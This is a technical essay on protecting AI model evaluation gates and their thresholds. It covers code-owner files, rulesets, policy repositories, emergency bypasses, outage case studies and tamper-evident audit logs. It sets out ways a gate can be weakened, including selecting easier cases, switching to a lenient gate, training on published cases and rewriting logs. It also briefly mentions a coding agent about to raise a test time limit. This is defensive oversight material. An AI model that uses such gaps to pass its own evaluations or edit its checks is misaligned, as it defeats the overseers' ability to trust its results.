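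Next, the company adds a code-owner file, a feature introduced in GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017). The file lists file-path patterns and the people or teams responsible for each. GitHub asks those owners to review changes to their files, and an administrator can require their approval. GitHub uses the version of the code-owner file on the target branch, so Ana can't remove the evaluation team as owner and lower the threshold in one pull request. She could try it in two, because anyone with write access can edit the code-owner file. GitHub's *About code owners* advises giving the file itself an owner.

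Code-owner files are easy to get wrong:

- If a line names two teams, either can approve. Adding Ana's team next to the evaluation team for convenience lets Ben approve her threshold change.
- The last matching pattern wins. A line near the bottom that gives all configuration files to the developers takes the threshold file away from the evaluation team.
- GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist. A typing error can leave the threshold file with no owner at all.

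None of these mistakes blocks anybody's work, so a team could go a long time without noticing one.

The company then moves to rulesets, which are named collections of rules kept on the platform. GitHub released them in July 2023. At the time, administrators were relying on scripts and scheduled jobs to keep protections consistent, and engineers often learned about a rule only when they reached a pull request. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, anyone who can read a repository can view its rulesets, but editing them takes administrator access or a custom role. A ruleset can also cover a whole organisation, and Ana can't loosen the organisation's rules even if she administers her own repository.

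GitHub rulesets can apply to administrators, whom the older branch protection rules exempt by default. In *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets*, Kaschimer recommends rulesets mainly for this reason and provides a sample for production use. The sample doesn't specify a source for its two required checks, so a team that copies it should name a trusted app there to prevent forged results.

A ruleset can also refuse any push that changes files in listed paths, which is about as close as GitHub comes to a read-only folder. This option is available for private and internal repositories on the Enterprise Cloud plan, and it also covers every fork, or linked copy, of the repository. If the company lists the folder that holds the 500 cases, Ana can't propose deleting or correcting a case, and she would have to ask someone on the ruleset's bypass list to make any correction.

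Required workflows prevent a developer from bypassing a gate by editing the pipeline definition in their own repository. They have been available in rulesets since 2023, and GitHub's *Requiring workflows with rulesets now supports the pull_request_target trigger* (2023) announced support for a third trigger. An organisation administrator chooses a workflow from a source repository, and that workflow must pass before a pull request can merge. GitHub ignores any filters that would limit the workflow to certain branches or paths. If the evaluation team also keeps the cases, scorer and threshold in the source repository, a developer can't change them by editing their own repository. The workflow runs only on pull requests and in merge queues, so the rule blocks direct pushes to the branches it covers, and GitHub warns against applying it to every branch.

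Some gate files have to stay in Ana's repository, such as tests that developers update along with the code. In November 2025, GitHub added a rule that can protect these files by requiring specific teams to approve changes to specific paths. A ruleset can list up to 15 teams, each with its own file patterns and a required number of approvals from zero to ten. Setting this number to zero only notifies the team. The requirement is kept in the ruleset, where Ana can't edit it. It can require two approvals from the evaluation team, whereas one approval from any owner satisfies the code-owner rule. GitHub intends the rule to supplement code-owner files, which can also name individuals. Pattern order also matters here, because a later exclusion can cancel an earlier match.

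Under the named-team rule, an approval counts only if the team has write permission in the repository. The evaluation team may not need that permission for its own work, and by default it also lets members trigger workflows and report check results. Naming a trusted app as the source of each required check removes their ability to report results for those checks.

### GitLab's policy repository and SonarQube's gate permission

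GitLab includes a separate policy repository in its top subscription tier. GitLab's *Security policy projects* describes a project that contains only policies and that an administrator links to other projects or to whole groups of them. By default, the policy project's Owners and Maintainers can edit the policies, while Developers can propose changes but can't merge them. GitLab suggests putting the policy project in its own group where possible, so that fewer people inherit rights over it from elsewhere in the organisation.

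A policy can add jobs to a project's pipeline. Under the strategy that GitLab's *Pipeline execution policies* recommends, the project's own pipeline file can't override those jobs. GitLab also ignores a developer's instruction to skip the pipeline unless the policy allows skipping. GitLab always includes policy jobs in two reserved stages, at the start and end of the pipeline, but it may ignore policy jobs in ordinary stages, depending on how the project has set up its pipeline.

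Developers can often set their own pipeline variables, the named values that a job reads when it starts, and this gives them another way to change how a gate behaves. GitLab's policy variables take precedence by default. An organisation can instead let developers override every variable except those on a list, but GitLab discourages this because it leaves open any variable that nobody thought to list. If the 500-case policy protects the variable that holds the threshold, but the evaluation script also reads an unprotected one that selects which cases to run, a developer could leave the threshold at 95% and run only the easier cases.

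GitLab also separates running a job from acting on its result. In its experimental check on policy pipelines, a failure blocks the merge only if the project has turned on the "Pipelines must succeed" setting. Otherwise the developer gets a warning. With the setting off, a model that scored 94% could still be merged even if the evaluation team controlled the entire 500-case policy.

SonarQube, SonarSource's code-quality tool, controls gates through permissions on its server rather than through a policy repository. SonarSource's *Managing custom quality gates* explains that changing a gate's conditions requires the Administer Quality Gates permission, which an administrator can also grant for a single gate. An evaluation team could therefore control its own gate without gaining control of other teams' gates.

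The weak point in Sonar's access controls is the choice of gate. According to Sonar's *Associating a quality gate with projects*, someone with permission to administer a project can attach it to a different gate, even without permission to edit gates. The most recent choice applies, whoever made it. If one gate requires 80% test coverage and another requires 50%, the project's administrator can switch to the lenient one without changing either threshold. GitLab handles this better because, according to its *Policy enforcement*, a project's owner controls only the project-level link, so a policy linked to the whole group stays in force.

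SonarQube's general user group can also supply the measurements, because by default it holds the permission to push analysis results to the server (Sonar, *Managing permissions*). Sonar recommends reviewing such defaults after installation, but a company that carefully restricts changes to its thresholds may still have overlooked this one.

### Where the chain of permissions ends

Every control so far depends on another. A path rule protects the 95% threshold, but that rule belongs to a ruleset that an administrator can edit, and someone else decides who is an administrator. Adding another rule to protect the top one doesn't remove the dependency, because somebody can edit the new rule too.

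Even a well-protected policy file can be undermined through the link between a project and its policies. GitLab's *Limit changing the security policy project to project owners* records that any Maintainer of a development project could once create, change or delete this link, so a Maintainer with no rights over the policies could detach the project from them. GitLab's developers proposed reserving the link for Owners. The current documentation requires an Owner or someone with a custom role that includes the right, so someone must also control who gets that role.

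GitLab lets an organisation write a policy that covers the policy project itself and requires extra approvals for any change to it. This is worth doing because it stops one Maintainer from quietly weakening a gate. However, an administrator of a self-managed server can still get around it by lowering the number of policies that GitLab allows, because GitLab stops enforcing any beyond the new limit. If the 500-case evaluation is the fifth of five policies, changing the limit from five to four turns it off. The policy file doesn't change, so nobody receives a request for approval.

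In practice, whoever controls the computer that stores the gate settings has final control over them. Sonar tells companies that have lost their administrator account to run queries directly on the database, which can make any existing user a system administrator. Anyone who can write to that database therefore controls every gate on the server, whatever the permission pages show. A company that uses a hosted service can't edit the database, so its most senior accounts have the most control within the company, and the provider's staff have final control.

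Keeping gate settings at a higher administrative level still reduces the number of people who can weaken a gate alone. Suppose a company has 60 developers with write access, five people on its evaluation team and three owners of its GitHub organisation. If the threshold is in a file with no review rule, any of the 60 can lower it. If an organisation ruleset requires two approvals from the evaluation team, lowering it takes two of the five team members or one of the three owners. The owners are also less likely to be submitting a model themselves, which would give them a reason to weaken the gate.

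The company still has to trust those three people to refuse a colleague who wants an exception, and to keep their accounts secure. Concentrating control makes a stolen password more dangerous, since a thief with one owner's password could open every gate in the organisation. In the two-founder company the chain hardly helps, because both founders are owners.

### Read-only is different from hidden

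Read-only configuration restricts who can change a gate's settings, while hidden configuration also restricts who can read them, so that developers learn whether they passed but not what the gate tested. Platforms are generally designed for users who can read the rules. On GitHub, anyone who can read a repository can see its rulesets. GitLab won't start a pipeline unless the person who triggers it can read the policy's pipeline file, although an administrator can grant access to that file without exposing the rest of the policy project.

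Developers usually need to read the tests too. A message that case 212 failed is little help to someone who can't see the case. People who read the tests also find faults in them. One researcher, for example, noticed that CORE-Bench's grader was rejecting "96.12". Tests also often specify details that the written requirements leave open.

One task in *FrogNano* shows that when tests are hidden, a vague requirement can make competent work fail. Kim and colleagues gave their agent three descriptions of the same fault in a statistics library, keeping the code and the hidden tests unchanged. The task was to find the narrowest interval that contained a given share of the data. One description didn't specify whether points at the ends of the interval counted as inside it, and every attempt failed. Another specified this and a few related details, and half the attempts passed. A third pointed to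 the faulty code and gave an input that triggered the error, and every attempt passed. This is a single task, and nobody tried it with the tests visible, but a solver who could read them might well have worked out how to treat the end points.

The best argument for hiding tests is that someone who can read them can work only on passing them and neglect everything else. In *FrogNano*'s batches of tasks, the tests covered only about 28% to 38% of the requirements in the written descriptions, so anyone who could read the tests would know which requirements they left out. The problem is worse for AI models, because a developer can train a model on the test questions, by accident or on purpose, and the model may then answer them without having the ability they were supposed to measure.

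Organisations can publish some evaluation cases if only the hidden ones count towards the gate. Suppose the gate requires a 95% pass rate and a model passes 470 of 500 cases, or 94%. The evaluation team publishes 100 cases, including six of the 30 that the model fails, and the developers train the model to pass those six without improving it on any others. If all 500 cases count, the model now passes 476, or 95.2%, and the gate lets it through. If only the 400 hidden cases count, it passes 376, which is still 94%, and the gate blocks it. The developers can still use the published cases to learn what the questions look like and to challenge the marking. The threshold and scoring rules can stay public, because knowing the pass mark doesn't help a model answer a question it has never seen.

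## Authorised threshold changes and emergency bypasses

Protecting the 95% threshold makes sense only while the threshold and the 500 test cases are both sensible, and eventually both will need to change. If a company changes its prices, the expected answer to a question about prices becomes wrong. If models improve until every candidate scores 99%, the gate no longer blocks anything. Some tests fail at random, and others turn out to measure politeness when customers cared about correctness.

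If nobody can change a gate, people find ways around it. As sashi_kumar argues in *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies* (2025), a design document for GitLab, companies whose approval rules block legitimate work often write their own workarounds or remove the rules from the affected projects. For example, if most of a team has contributed to a release branch, there may be nobody left who is allowed to approve merging it into main.

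The GitLab feature request *Exceptions to Bypass "Pipeline Must Succeed" Setting* lists other failures that arguably shouldn't block a merge, including false alarms from security scanners, flaky tests and test server outages. The remedy for a false alarm is a better test, whereas an outage needs a single exception until the servers are back.

### Corrections, lower thresholds, exceptions and switching off

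There are four ways to change or set aside a gate's verdict, and it is easy to ask for one and get another.

| Act | What it affects | How long it should last | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a test | The faulty case, for every later candidate | Permanently | Someone who knows the right answer and has no candidate waiting |
| Lower a threshold | Every later candidate | Until a set date, then a fresh decision | The threshold's owner, who should have no stake in the next release |
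| Grant one exception | One version of one model | Until another version replaces it | Whoever will answer for any harm that version does, from outside the team that built it |
| Switch the gate off | Every candidate and every measurement | Hours, with a set end | The gate's owner and a senior manager with no release waiting |

Correcting a test should not change the standard, so the approver should ask whether anyone checked the passing cases for the same faults.

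If a company decides to release a model that scores 94% against a 95% threshold, granting an exception is usually safest, because the next model still has to reach 95%. Lowering the threshold to 94% would also let through later models that nobody has considered. But a company that grants exceptions for six releases in a row no longer has a 95% threshold in practice, and it should either change the number openly or start enforcing it.

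An edit that looks minor can switch a gate off. Guidewire, which makes software for insurers, lets customers mark a check as required or optional, and its *Deployment checks* suggests making a check optional as an alternative to deleting it. According to Guidewire's *Quality gates*, if an optional check fails, the gate's status is "Passing with warnings". People can still see the failure, but that check can no longer block a release. Clearing the "Required" box should therefore need the same approval as switching the check off.

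### A procedure for lowering a threshold

Lowering a threshold needs the most formal procedure, because a tiny edit affects every later release. Five steps cover most of what can go wrong:

1. The requester writes down the proposed value and the reason for it.
2. The requester gathers the evidence before anyone knows the next candidate's score.
3. Someone without a stake in that release approves or refuses the request.
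4. The approver sets an expiry date, when the old threshold returns unless somebody makes the case again.
5. Before the new value takes effect, the evaluation team re-runs earlier releases and blocked candidates to see which would pass.

The evidence has to come before the model is scored because once a model has scored 94%, its developers will look for reasons why 94% is enough. This safeguard isn't perfect, since people who have trained a model can often guess its score. The re-run has to include blocked candidates because the earlier releases have already reached 95% and will mostly clear 93%. Candidates that scored between 93% and 95% are a better guide to what the change would let in.

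Suppose the evaluation team replaces 150 outdated cases in the 500-case set with harder ones. In March, before the next model is ready, the team re-runs three earlier releases that served customers well. All three reached 95% on the old set, but they score 93.4%, 93.8% and 94.2% on the revised set. Two candidates that the gate blocked for serious mistakes score 91.0% and 91.8%. The team asks to lower the threshold from 95% to 93%, and a manager from another division approves the change until September. In April the next model passes 470 cases, or 94%, and the company releases it.

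This is a good request because the new threshold keeps the standard roughly where it was, since the sound releases pass and the faulty candidates fail. Five models are limited evidence, though, which is one reason the change has an expiry date.

Suppose the evaluation cases are unchanged, and a model scores 94% against a 95% threshold the day before its release. An engineer asks to lower the threshold to 93% because the shortfall is within the margin of error. The engineer is right about that, but a lower threshold also makes it easier for weaker models to pass by chance. On 500 cases, a model with a true pass rate of 92% has a less than 1% chance of reaching 95% and about a 23% chance of reaching 93%. The engineer has also given no evidence that customers would be well served at 93%.

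The approver should refuse. If the Friday deadline really matters, the team can request an exception for this one model and explain why its known failures are tolerable. If the engineer later finds good evidence for 93%, the new threshold can apply starting with the next candidate.

### Ratchets and lucky results

A ratchet lets a threshold tighten automatically but loosen only with approval. In the simplest version, whenever a candidate beats the threshold, its score becomes the new threshold. This stops standards from slipping unnoticed, and nobody has to argue for each increase. It works well for measurements that come out the same every time, such as the number of untested lines in a program.

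Model evaluations are noisier. If a model has an independent chance p of passing each of n cases, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the random error, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05/500) ≈ 0.0097

That is about one percentage point for a model with a true pass rate of 95%. About a third of its runs will differ from the true rate by a point or more.

Suppose that ten candidates in a row have a true pass rate of exactly 95%, and that the ratchet starts at 95%. The threshold rises to the highest score, which averages about 96.4% through luck alone. An eleventh candidate of the same quality then has about a 10% chance of passing, compared with about 55% under a fixed threshold of 95%.

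The developers of the eleventh model will probably ask for a lower threshold, and their request will be justified. But an approver who keeps receiving such requests may stop reading them carefully. The developers might also re-run the evaluation until the model passes by chance, which would raise the threshold further.

One remedy is to raise the threshold only to the candidate's score minus two standard errors. A score of 98% would raise it to 96.7%, and a score of 96.4% would leave it at 95%. A model with a true rate of 95% would raise the threshold in about 3% of runs, compared with nearly half under the simple ratchet. Adding cases also helps, but halving the standard error requires four times as many cases, or 2,000. The calculation overstates the noise for a model that fails mostly the same cases on every run, so a team should measure the variation in its own scores before choosing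 a margin.

Phoenix's *How to Protect Your Coding Harness from Longer Integration Test Runs* describes a set of tests with a 120-second time limit, which a coding agent was about to raise to 180 seconds by changing one setting. Phoenix argues that each such increase seems justified at the time and that in practice nobody reverses it. Phoenix's remedy was to block agents from raising the limit and to exempt individual slow tests. This is one developer's experience, but exempting one test is a smaller concession than giving every test more time.

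### Emergency bypasses

Some releases can't wait for five steps. Suppose the model now serving customers starts revealing their home addresses, and the repaired version scores 94%, which is below the gate's threshold. The company should release the repair anyway, because the alternative is to keep running the model that is leaking addresses.

An emergency bypass allows a release to go ahead without passing the gate. Engineers often call it "break glass", after the pane on a fire alarm. A good bypass is restricted to named people, limits what they can do and leads to a review afterwards.

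Each GitHub ruleset has its own bypass list. According to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, the list can include roles, teams and apps. Adding the write role would let every developer with write access skip the gate, so a company should grant bypass access more narrowly. Since May 2026, administrators have also been able to add individual users to a repository's list, so they no longer need to create a team for one person (GitHub, 2026).

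GitHub offers three modes:

- "Always allow": GitHub evaluates the rules and prompts the person to bypass them. The person may also push changes directly, without a pull request.
- "For pull requests only": the person must open a pull request, but can then merge it without meeting the rules.
- "Exempt": GitHub doesn't evaluate the rules and shows no prompt.

GitHub's "For pull requests only" bypass mode suits emergencies best, because opening a pull request takes little time and shows what changed. *New ruleset bypass type* (GitHub, 2025) announced exemptions for trusted automation that makes many changes. GitHub's *Setting ruleset bypasses for repository migrations* describes using them for repository imports, which can fail if evaluating the rules takes too long. A person on call shouldn't have an exemption, since GitHub would skip the rules for them without a prompt, even when there is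 no emergency.

A bypass applies to a whole ruleset. If one ruleset requires both the evaluation and a code review, anyone allowed to skip the evaluation can also skip the review. Mergify's *GitHub Rulesets Compatibility* recommends separate rulesets with different bypass modes. Mergify, a tool that queues and merges pull requests, sometimes needs to be on the bypass list itself. It then enforces many of GitHub's rules, including required checks, but does not enforce required workflows. If a company runs its evaluation as a required workflow, adding Mergify to that ruleset's bypass list could therefore let pull requests merge without passing the evaluation.

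GitHub can make contributors request each exception to push rules, which block certain files. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* describes how a designated group approves or denies each request. This is a better design than a standing permission, but it doesn't cover a failed evaluation.

Administrators at Guidewire's customers can bypass a gate in two ways. They can promote a build (move it to the next environment) whatever the gate's status. The request shown in Guidewire's *Promote a build* specifies the build and its destination but has no field for a reason, so a company would have to collect reasons elsewhere. Administrators can also override a deployment check, and its status then reads "Successful[overridden]", which helps people distinguish it from a real pass later.

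After the emergency, the team should run the skipped gate on the version it released, preferably within a day or two. Someone who took no part in the bypass should read the result. If the version fails, the company has to fix it, withdraw it or grant it a proper exception. Someone also has to revoke any temporary permission, since GitHub's instructions for bypass lists include no expiry date. GitLab's *UX*, a proposal on more flexible policies, includes emergency overrides with time limits.

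### What a lapse does to later claims

SLSA's continuity rule requires an organisation to restart its claim of continuous enforcement after a control lapses. In SLSA's example, the main branch is at revision a when someone turns on control t. The next revision, b, is the first that t protects, so continuity starts at b. Any revision that enters the branch while t is off resets continuity.

Suppose the 500-case evaluation has protected a branch since revision 100. An administrator switches it off for an hour, during which revision 141 enters the branch. The company can then claim continuous enforcement only from revision 142. This discourages casual lapses, because customers who check the claim can see that enforcement restarted.

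The restart doesn't test revision 141, however, and whatever entered the branch in that hour is still there. The evaluation will catch a fault from revision 141 only if it lowers a later candidate's score enough to fail the gate, so the team still has to run the evaluation it skipped.

SLSA doesn't specify whether one emergency bypass by an authorised person counts as a lapse in continuity. It allows permanent exceptions for trusted robots and lets organisations remove content for legal or privacy reasons, but neither provision covers an engineer who merges an urgent repair. The cautious reading is that the bypass is a lapse and continuity restarts after it.

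### Harm from bypasses and from rigid gates

Bypasses have caused serious outages. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes two at Microsoft's web traffic delivery service of the same name. In one, a software defect produced faulty configuration data on 7 October 2025, and a protection system stopped it from spreading. Two days later, engineers bypassed that system while clearing stuck data by hand, and the faulty data spread and disrupted the service, mainly in Europe (about 6%) and Africa (about 16%). Microsoft then changed its tools and procedures so that even internal maintenance has to pass the same checks.

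On 29 October, different faulty data passed every check because it caused a crash only after the checks had finished. By then, the system had saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" version, which it uses for automatic rollback. Closing the bypass would not have prevented this. Microsoft also added stages to the rollout, so in December 2025 a configuration change took about 45 minutes to reach the whole network, up from 5 to 10. Microsoft planned to shorten that again, but until then customers with urgent repairs also had to wait.

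The internet company Cloudflare had a worldwide outage on 2 July 2019. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) analyses Cloudflare's account of it. Cloudflare could send firewall rules to its whole network in seconds to respond to new attacks. Its procedures also let routine rule changes go out this way, and one of them caused the outage by overloading processors. Repair was slow because the rollback plan required two complete builds. Staff also had to reach internal systems through a bypass they rarely used, and some had lost access because a security feature disabled credentials that people didn't use often.

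Two Cloudflare outages in late 2025 involved similar problems. According to the company's *Code Orange* (2025), both began with configuration changes that skipped the gates used for software, and in both, security controls kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Only a handful of people had emergency access at the time. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup routes into 18 important services and practised using them in a drill with more than 200 staff.

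Microsoft closed a bypass that let untested changes reach customers. That is compatible with Cloudflare's decision to widen a bypass, which gave more engineers access to repair tools. Cloudflare also began rolling out most of its own configuration changes gradually, with automatic checks. However, the wider access gives attackers more accounts to steal.

Returning to an earlier release should usually be quicker than releasing something new, because the earlier version has already passed the gate. Microsoft's second outage shows that a saved version may also be faulty, so a team should keep several and be able to choose among them.

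Labelling a change urgent can also reduce scrutiny, even if nobody invokes an emergency bypass. On 18 September 2025, work on a firewall at Optus, an Australian telephone company, blocked emergency calls for almost 14 hours. Only 150 of 605 attempted calls connected, according to coverage of Kerry Schott's independent review republished by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association. RNZ (2025) reported that two of the failed calls resulted in deaths. Optus's contractor, Nokia, had classified the work as both "urgent" and "no impact", so the change skipped a deeper engineering review. Preparation had begun on 5 August, which makes the urgent label hard to understand.

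The deeper review might not have helped, since three peer reviews had already missed that the plan didn't redirect the calls. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) criticises Schott for blaming carelessness without asking why the classifications made sense to the people who chose them, so it is unclear whether anyone meant to avoid scrutiny. Either way, someone outside the team that wants a change should decide whether it is urgent enough for a lighter review.

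## Audit logs of changes to gates

However well a company protects its gates, a few people can still change or skip them. The company with three GitHub owners relies on all three not to change the 95% threshold, and the engineer on call can release an urgent repair that hasn't passed. An audit log lets other people find out what they did and, if possible, undo it, but it can't stop them from doing it.

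### When detection is enough

A preventive control blocks a bad change, while a detective control only reveals it afterwards. GitHub's rulesets can work either way. Enterprise Cloud customers can put a ruleset in "evaluate" mode, which shows how the rules would have applied without enforcing them. If an administrator switches the 500-case ruleset to this mode, a model that scores 94% can be merged, although anyone who looks can still see that it failed.

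Detection is enough if the company can reverse the release and repair any harm it caused. Suppose somebody improperly lowers the threshold to 93%, and the model that gets through misquotes 200 prices a day. If the evaluation team reads the log once a week, up to about 1,400 wrong quotes could go out before anyone notices. A same-day alert would limit that to about 200. In both cases the company can return to the earlier model and compensate the customers.

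An audit log is not enough when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, because the company can't recall the copies. That release needs a gate that can block it, and so does the release of a model that would reveal customers' home addresses.

Audit logs can reveal misuse by people who are allowed to change gates. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) recommends logging privileged actions partly to catch misuse by authorised users and by intruders who have taken over their accounts. A log may also deter people, though probably only if they expect somebody to read it.

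### What a log entry should contain

FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* sets out NIST's logging rules as the US government applies them to cloud services. An audit record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. An entry could meet these requirements by recording that a named engineer successfully edited a gate's settings on 16 March, without showing whether the engineer raised or lowered the threshold. Organisations can require additional details, and they should do so for gates.

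The March change to the 500-case gate, in which a manager let the evaluation team lower the threshold after it had replaced 150 cases with harder ones, could produce this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 16 March 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Actor | The evaluation team's coding agent, through its own account |
| On behalf of | An engineer on the evaluation team |
| Setting | Pass threshold, 500-case evaluation |
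| Old value | 95% |
| New value | 93% until 30 September, then 95% |
| Approver | A manager in another division |
| Revision approved | The hash (a digital fingerprint) of the exact change |
| Reason | On the revised cases, three sound releases scored 93.4% to 94.2% and two faulty candidates scored 91.0% and 91.8% |
| Releases judged under this setting | April model: 470 of 500, passed |

The log entry should include the approved revision because an approval can become attached to changes the approver never saw. GitHub once let users create a merge locally, add unreviewed changes and push it to a protected branch. The record then showed an approved pull request, although the merged code differed from the approved code. GitHub now rejects such a merge unless its contents match the version GitHub generates.

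The pipeline should add a new log entry each time the gate runs, including a hash of the configuration it used. Nobody should be able to edit earlier entries, because a log that people can change later is poor evidence. If the company later decides that a 93% threshold was a mistake, it can search for that configuration's hash and list every model that passed under it. Comparing release times with the times of threshold changes is less reliable, because an evaluation may start before a change and finish after it.

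The entry also has to distinguish an agent from the person it works for. GitHub's documentation lists a field for this on some events, such as opening a pull request or submitting a review, but not on editing a ruleset or overriding a branch's rules. An agent that edits a ruleset through an administrator's account may therefore look just like the administrator in the log. A company can avoid this by giving the agent its own account. Otherwise, it can give the agent its own access token, since GitHub's entries include a token number that could separate the agent's actions from the person's.

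### Changes that version history misses

If the 95% threshold is in a file in the repository, Git's history already shows the old value, the new value and the commit that changed it. But the list of required checks is a platform setting, not a file in the repository, so Git does not record when an administrator removes the evaluation from that list.

The platform's own log fills much of this gap. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* includes these events:

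| What somebody did | Event name | Details that GitHub lists |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a ruleset | `repository_ruleset.update` | Rules and bypass-list members added or deleted; previous enforcement status |
| Changed the enforcement of required checks on a branch | `protected_branch.update_required_status_checks_enforcement_level` | The branch rule's name and an enforcement level |
| Overrode a branch's rules as an administrator | `protected_branch.policy_override` | The branch, its state before and after, and codes for what was overridden |
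| Changed a person's access to a repository | `repo.update_member` | Old and new permissions |
| Changed a stored variable | `repo.update_actions_variable` | The variable's name, but neither value |
| Changed the default branch | `repo.update_default_branch` | Neither the old branch nor the new one |

GitHub also has events for changing or deleting a deployment protection rule, which is a gate later in the pipeline, through its programming interface.

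If a company keeps its threshold in a GitHub variable, the log will show that somebody changed the variable but not that it went from 95 to 93, which is a good reason to keep the threshold in a file. Changing the default branch is also worth an alert, because GitHub takes the protected copy of some workflows from that branch. Somebody could make an old branch with a weaker evaluation the default without editing a workflow.

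The ruleset event has no field for why the administrator made the edit. A company that wants to know the reasons has to collect them elsewhere, for example by requiring a written request and putting the request number in the ruleset's name.

### Hash chains

An audit log is unreliable if the person who lowered a gate's threshold can also edit the log. A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect such an edit, though it doesn't prevent one.

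The basic tool is a hash function, written H, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), researchers found such a pair for an older function, SHA-1, in 2017, but its successor SHA-256 still seems sound.

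In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry e_i covers both that entry and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Suppose the log has four entries:

- e_1: the evaluation team sets the threshold to 95%;
- e_2: an engineer lowers it to 93%;
- e_3: the company releases a model;
- e_4: the engineer restores the threshold to 95%.

The engineer later rewrites e_2 as "corrected a spelling mistake". An auditor who recalculates H(h_1, e_2) now gets a result that differs from the stored h_2. If the engineer also replaces h_2, the mismatch moves to h_3, which depends on the old h_2, so hiding the edit requires changing every later hash. Git's history is similar because each commit's identifier depends on the ones before it.

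But the formula contains no secret, so an insider who can write to the whole log can alter e_2 and recalculate h_2, h_3 and h_4 in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be consistent. The auditor can catch this only by comparing the new h_4 with a copy of the old one kept where the insider can't change it, such as on the auditor's own computer or in a newspaper.

A saved hash protects only the entries that precede it. If the pipeline sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every midnight, an insider has until then to rewrite that day's entries. Cutting entries off the end leaves a valid chain, so the auditor has to check that the log still contains the last saved hash. A mismatch shows that somebody changed the log but doesn't recover the original text, so the company also needs a separate backup.

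### Merkle trees and short proofs

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs every entry between it and a trusted hash. This is easy for a company that changes its gates a few hundred times a year, but it becomes a burden if the log also holds every pipeline run or if many outsiders want to check it.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) tested an alternative to hash chains on a log of 80 million events. Their design needed about 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

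The design uses a Merkle tree, in which the computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. Take a log of eight entries, where r_3 is the hash of entry 3 and r_1–4 is the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. An auditor who holds a trusted copy of the root wants to confirm that entry 3, a threshold change, is in the log. The server sends the entry and three hashes: r_4, r_1–2 and r_5–8. The auditor then calculates:

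1. r_3 = H(e_3)
2. r_3–4 = H(r_3, r_4)
3. r_1–4 = H(r_1–2, r_3–4)
4. root = H(r_1–4, r_5–8)

If the result matches the trusted root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the server sent it. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of N entries needs about log₂ N hashes, or three for eight entries and 20 for a million.

A similar proof shows that nobody has altered earlier entries. Suppose the auditor saved the root r_1–4 when the log had four entries. The server sends r_5–8, and the auditor checks that H(r_1–4, r_5–8) gives the current root. If somebody had since altered entry 3, the check would fail. Other log sizes take more hashes, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the log's size.

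The best-known use of transparent logs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to verify websites' identities. As *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains, Google's Chrome browser can check that a certificate is in a known log before accepting it, and auditors can scan the logs for improperly issued certificates. The logs make it hard to use a bad certificate secretly, though they don't prevent someone from issuing one. A company could likewise refuse to deploy any model whose gate result isn't in the log.

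A dishonest server operator can still keep two logs, and could show customers one in which the threshold never changed and employees the real one. Each log would pass every check on its own. But the operator could never switch anyone from one log to the other, and a customer and an employee who compared roots would discover the deception. If the server signs each root, the operator can't easily deny having issued both. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass the roots they receive to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

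### Signed records of which controls were in force

A customer who receives a release usually can't read the developer's audit log, but under SLSA they can check its source provenance. This is a signed statement of how a revision was created, and from Source Level 2 upwards the platform that hosts the code must produce one for each new revision. It records who made the change, when, and which technical controls the platform enforced. The platform must create it at the time of the change, so a developer can't write a favorable account after a customer complains.

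SLSA lets each platform choose the format of its source provenance, but it standardises a shorter summary that identifies the revision, who verified it, when, and the SLSA level it reached. An organisation can add its own properties with names that begin "ORG_SOURCE_". The company with the 500-case gate might add "ORG_SOURCE_EVAL_500" to the summary for every revision for which the platform enforced the evaluation, and it would have to document what the property means.

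A property that records only a pass would look the same whether the gate's threshold was 95% or 93%. The company should include the threshold in the property's documented meaning, or publish an additional statement with the test results and a hash of the gate configuration. This is especially important if the gate files are in a separate repository, because the project's revision identifier doesn't cover them.

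The summary also omits how long a control has been in force, although SLSA lists this as a possible addition. A customer who sees only the summary can't tell a gate that has run for three years from one enabled yesterday.

### Who controls the log

NIST's basic AU-9 control requires an organisation to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert chosen people when it detects any of these. It doesn't require the log's administrators to be different people from those whose actions it records, so an administrator with permission to delete entries doesn't count as unauthorised, even when the entries record their own actions.

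NIST's control enhancement AU-9(4) limits the management of logging to a subset of privileged users. NIST explains that privileged users who are themselves being audited may interfere with the logging or alter the records. But the organisation chooses the subset, so it could pick the same administrator who edits the gates and still comply. NIST's guidance on separation of duties, in AC-5, is clearer that different people should edit the gates and manage the logging.

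Many organisations don't have to adopt even that enhancement. csf.tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* lists it in NIST's baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems, but not low-impact ones. FedRAMP requires AU-9(4) in its Classes C and D but not in Class B, which has fewer requirements. Only Class D also requires storing logs on a physically separate system and protecting them with cryptography. None of the three classes includes AU-9(5), which requires two people to authorise moving or deleting log records and would stop a lone administrator from removing an entry.

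For a release gate, the enhancements are worth adopting at any baseline. The platform should copy each entry to a system that the gate's administrators can't write to, and the people who run that system should have no control over gates. In the two-founder company, neither founder is independent, so the copy would have to go to someone outside the company, such as an accountant or a customer.

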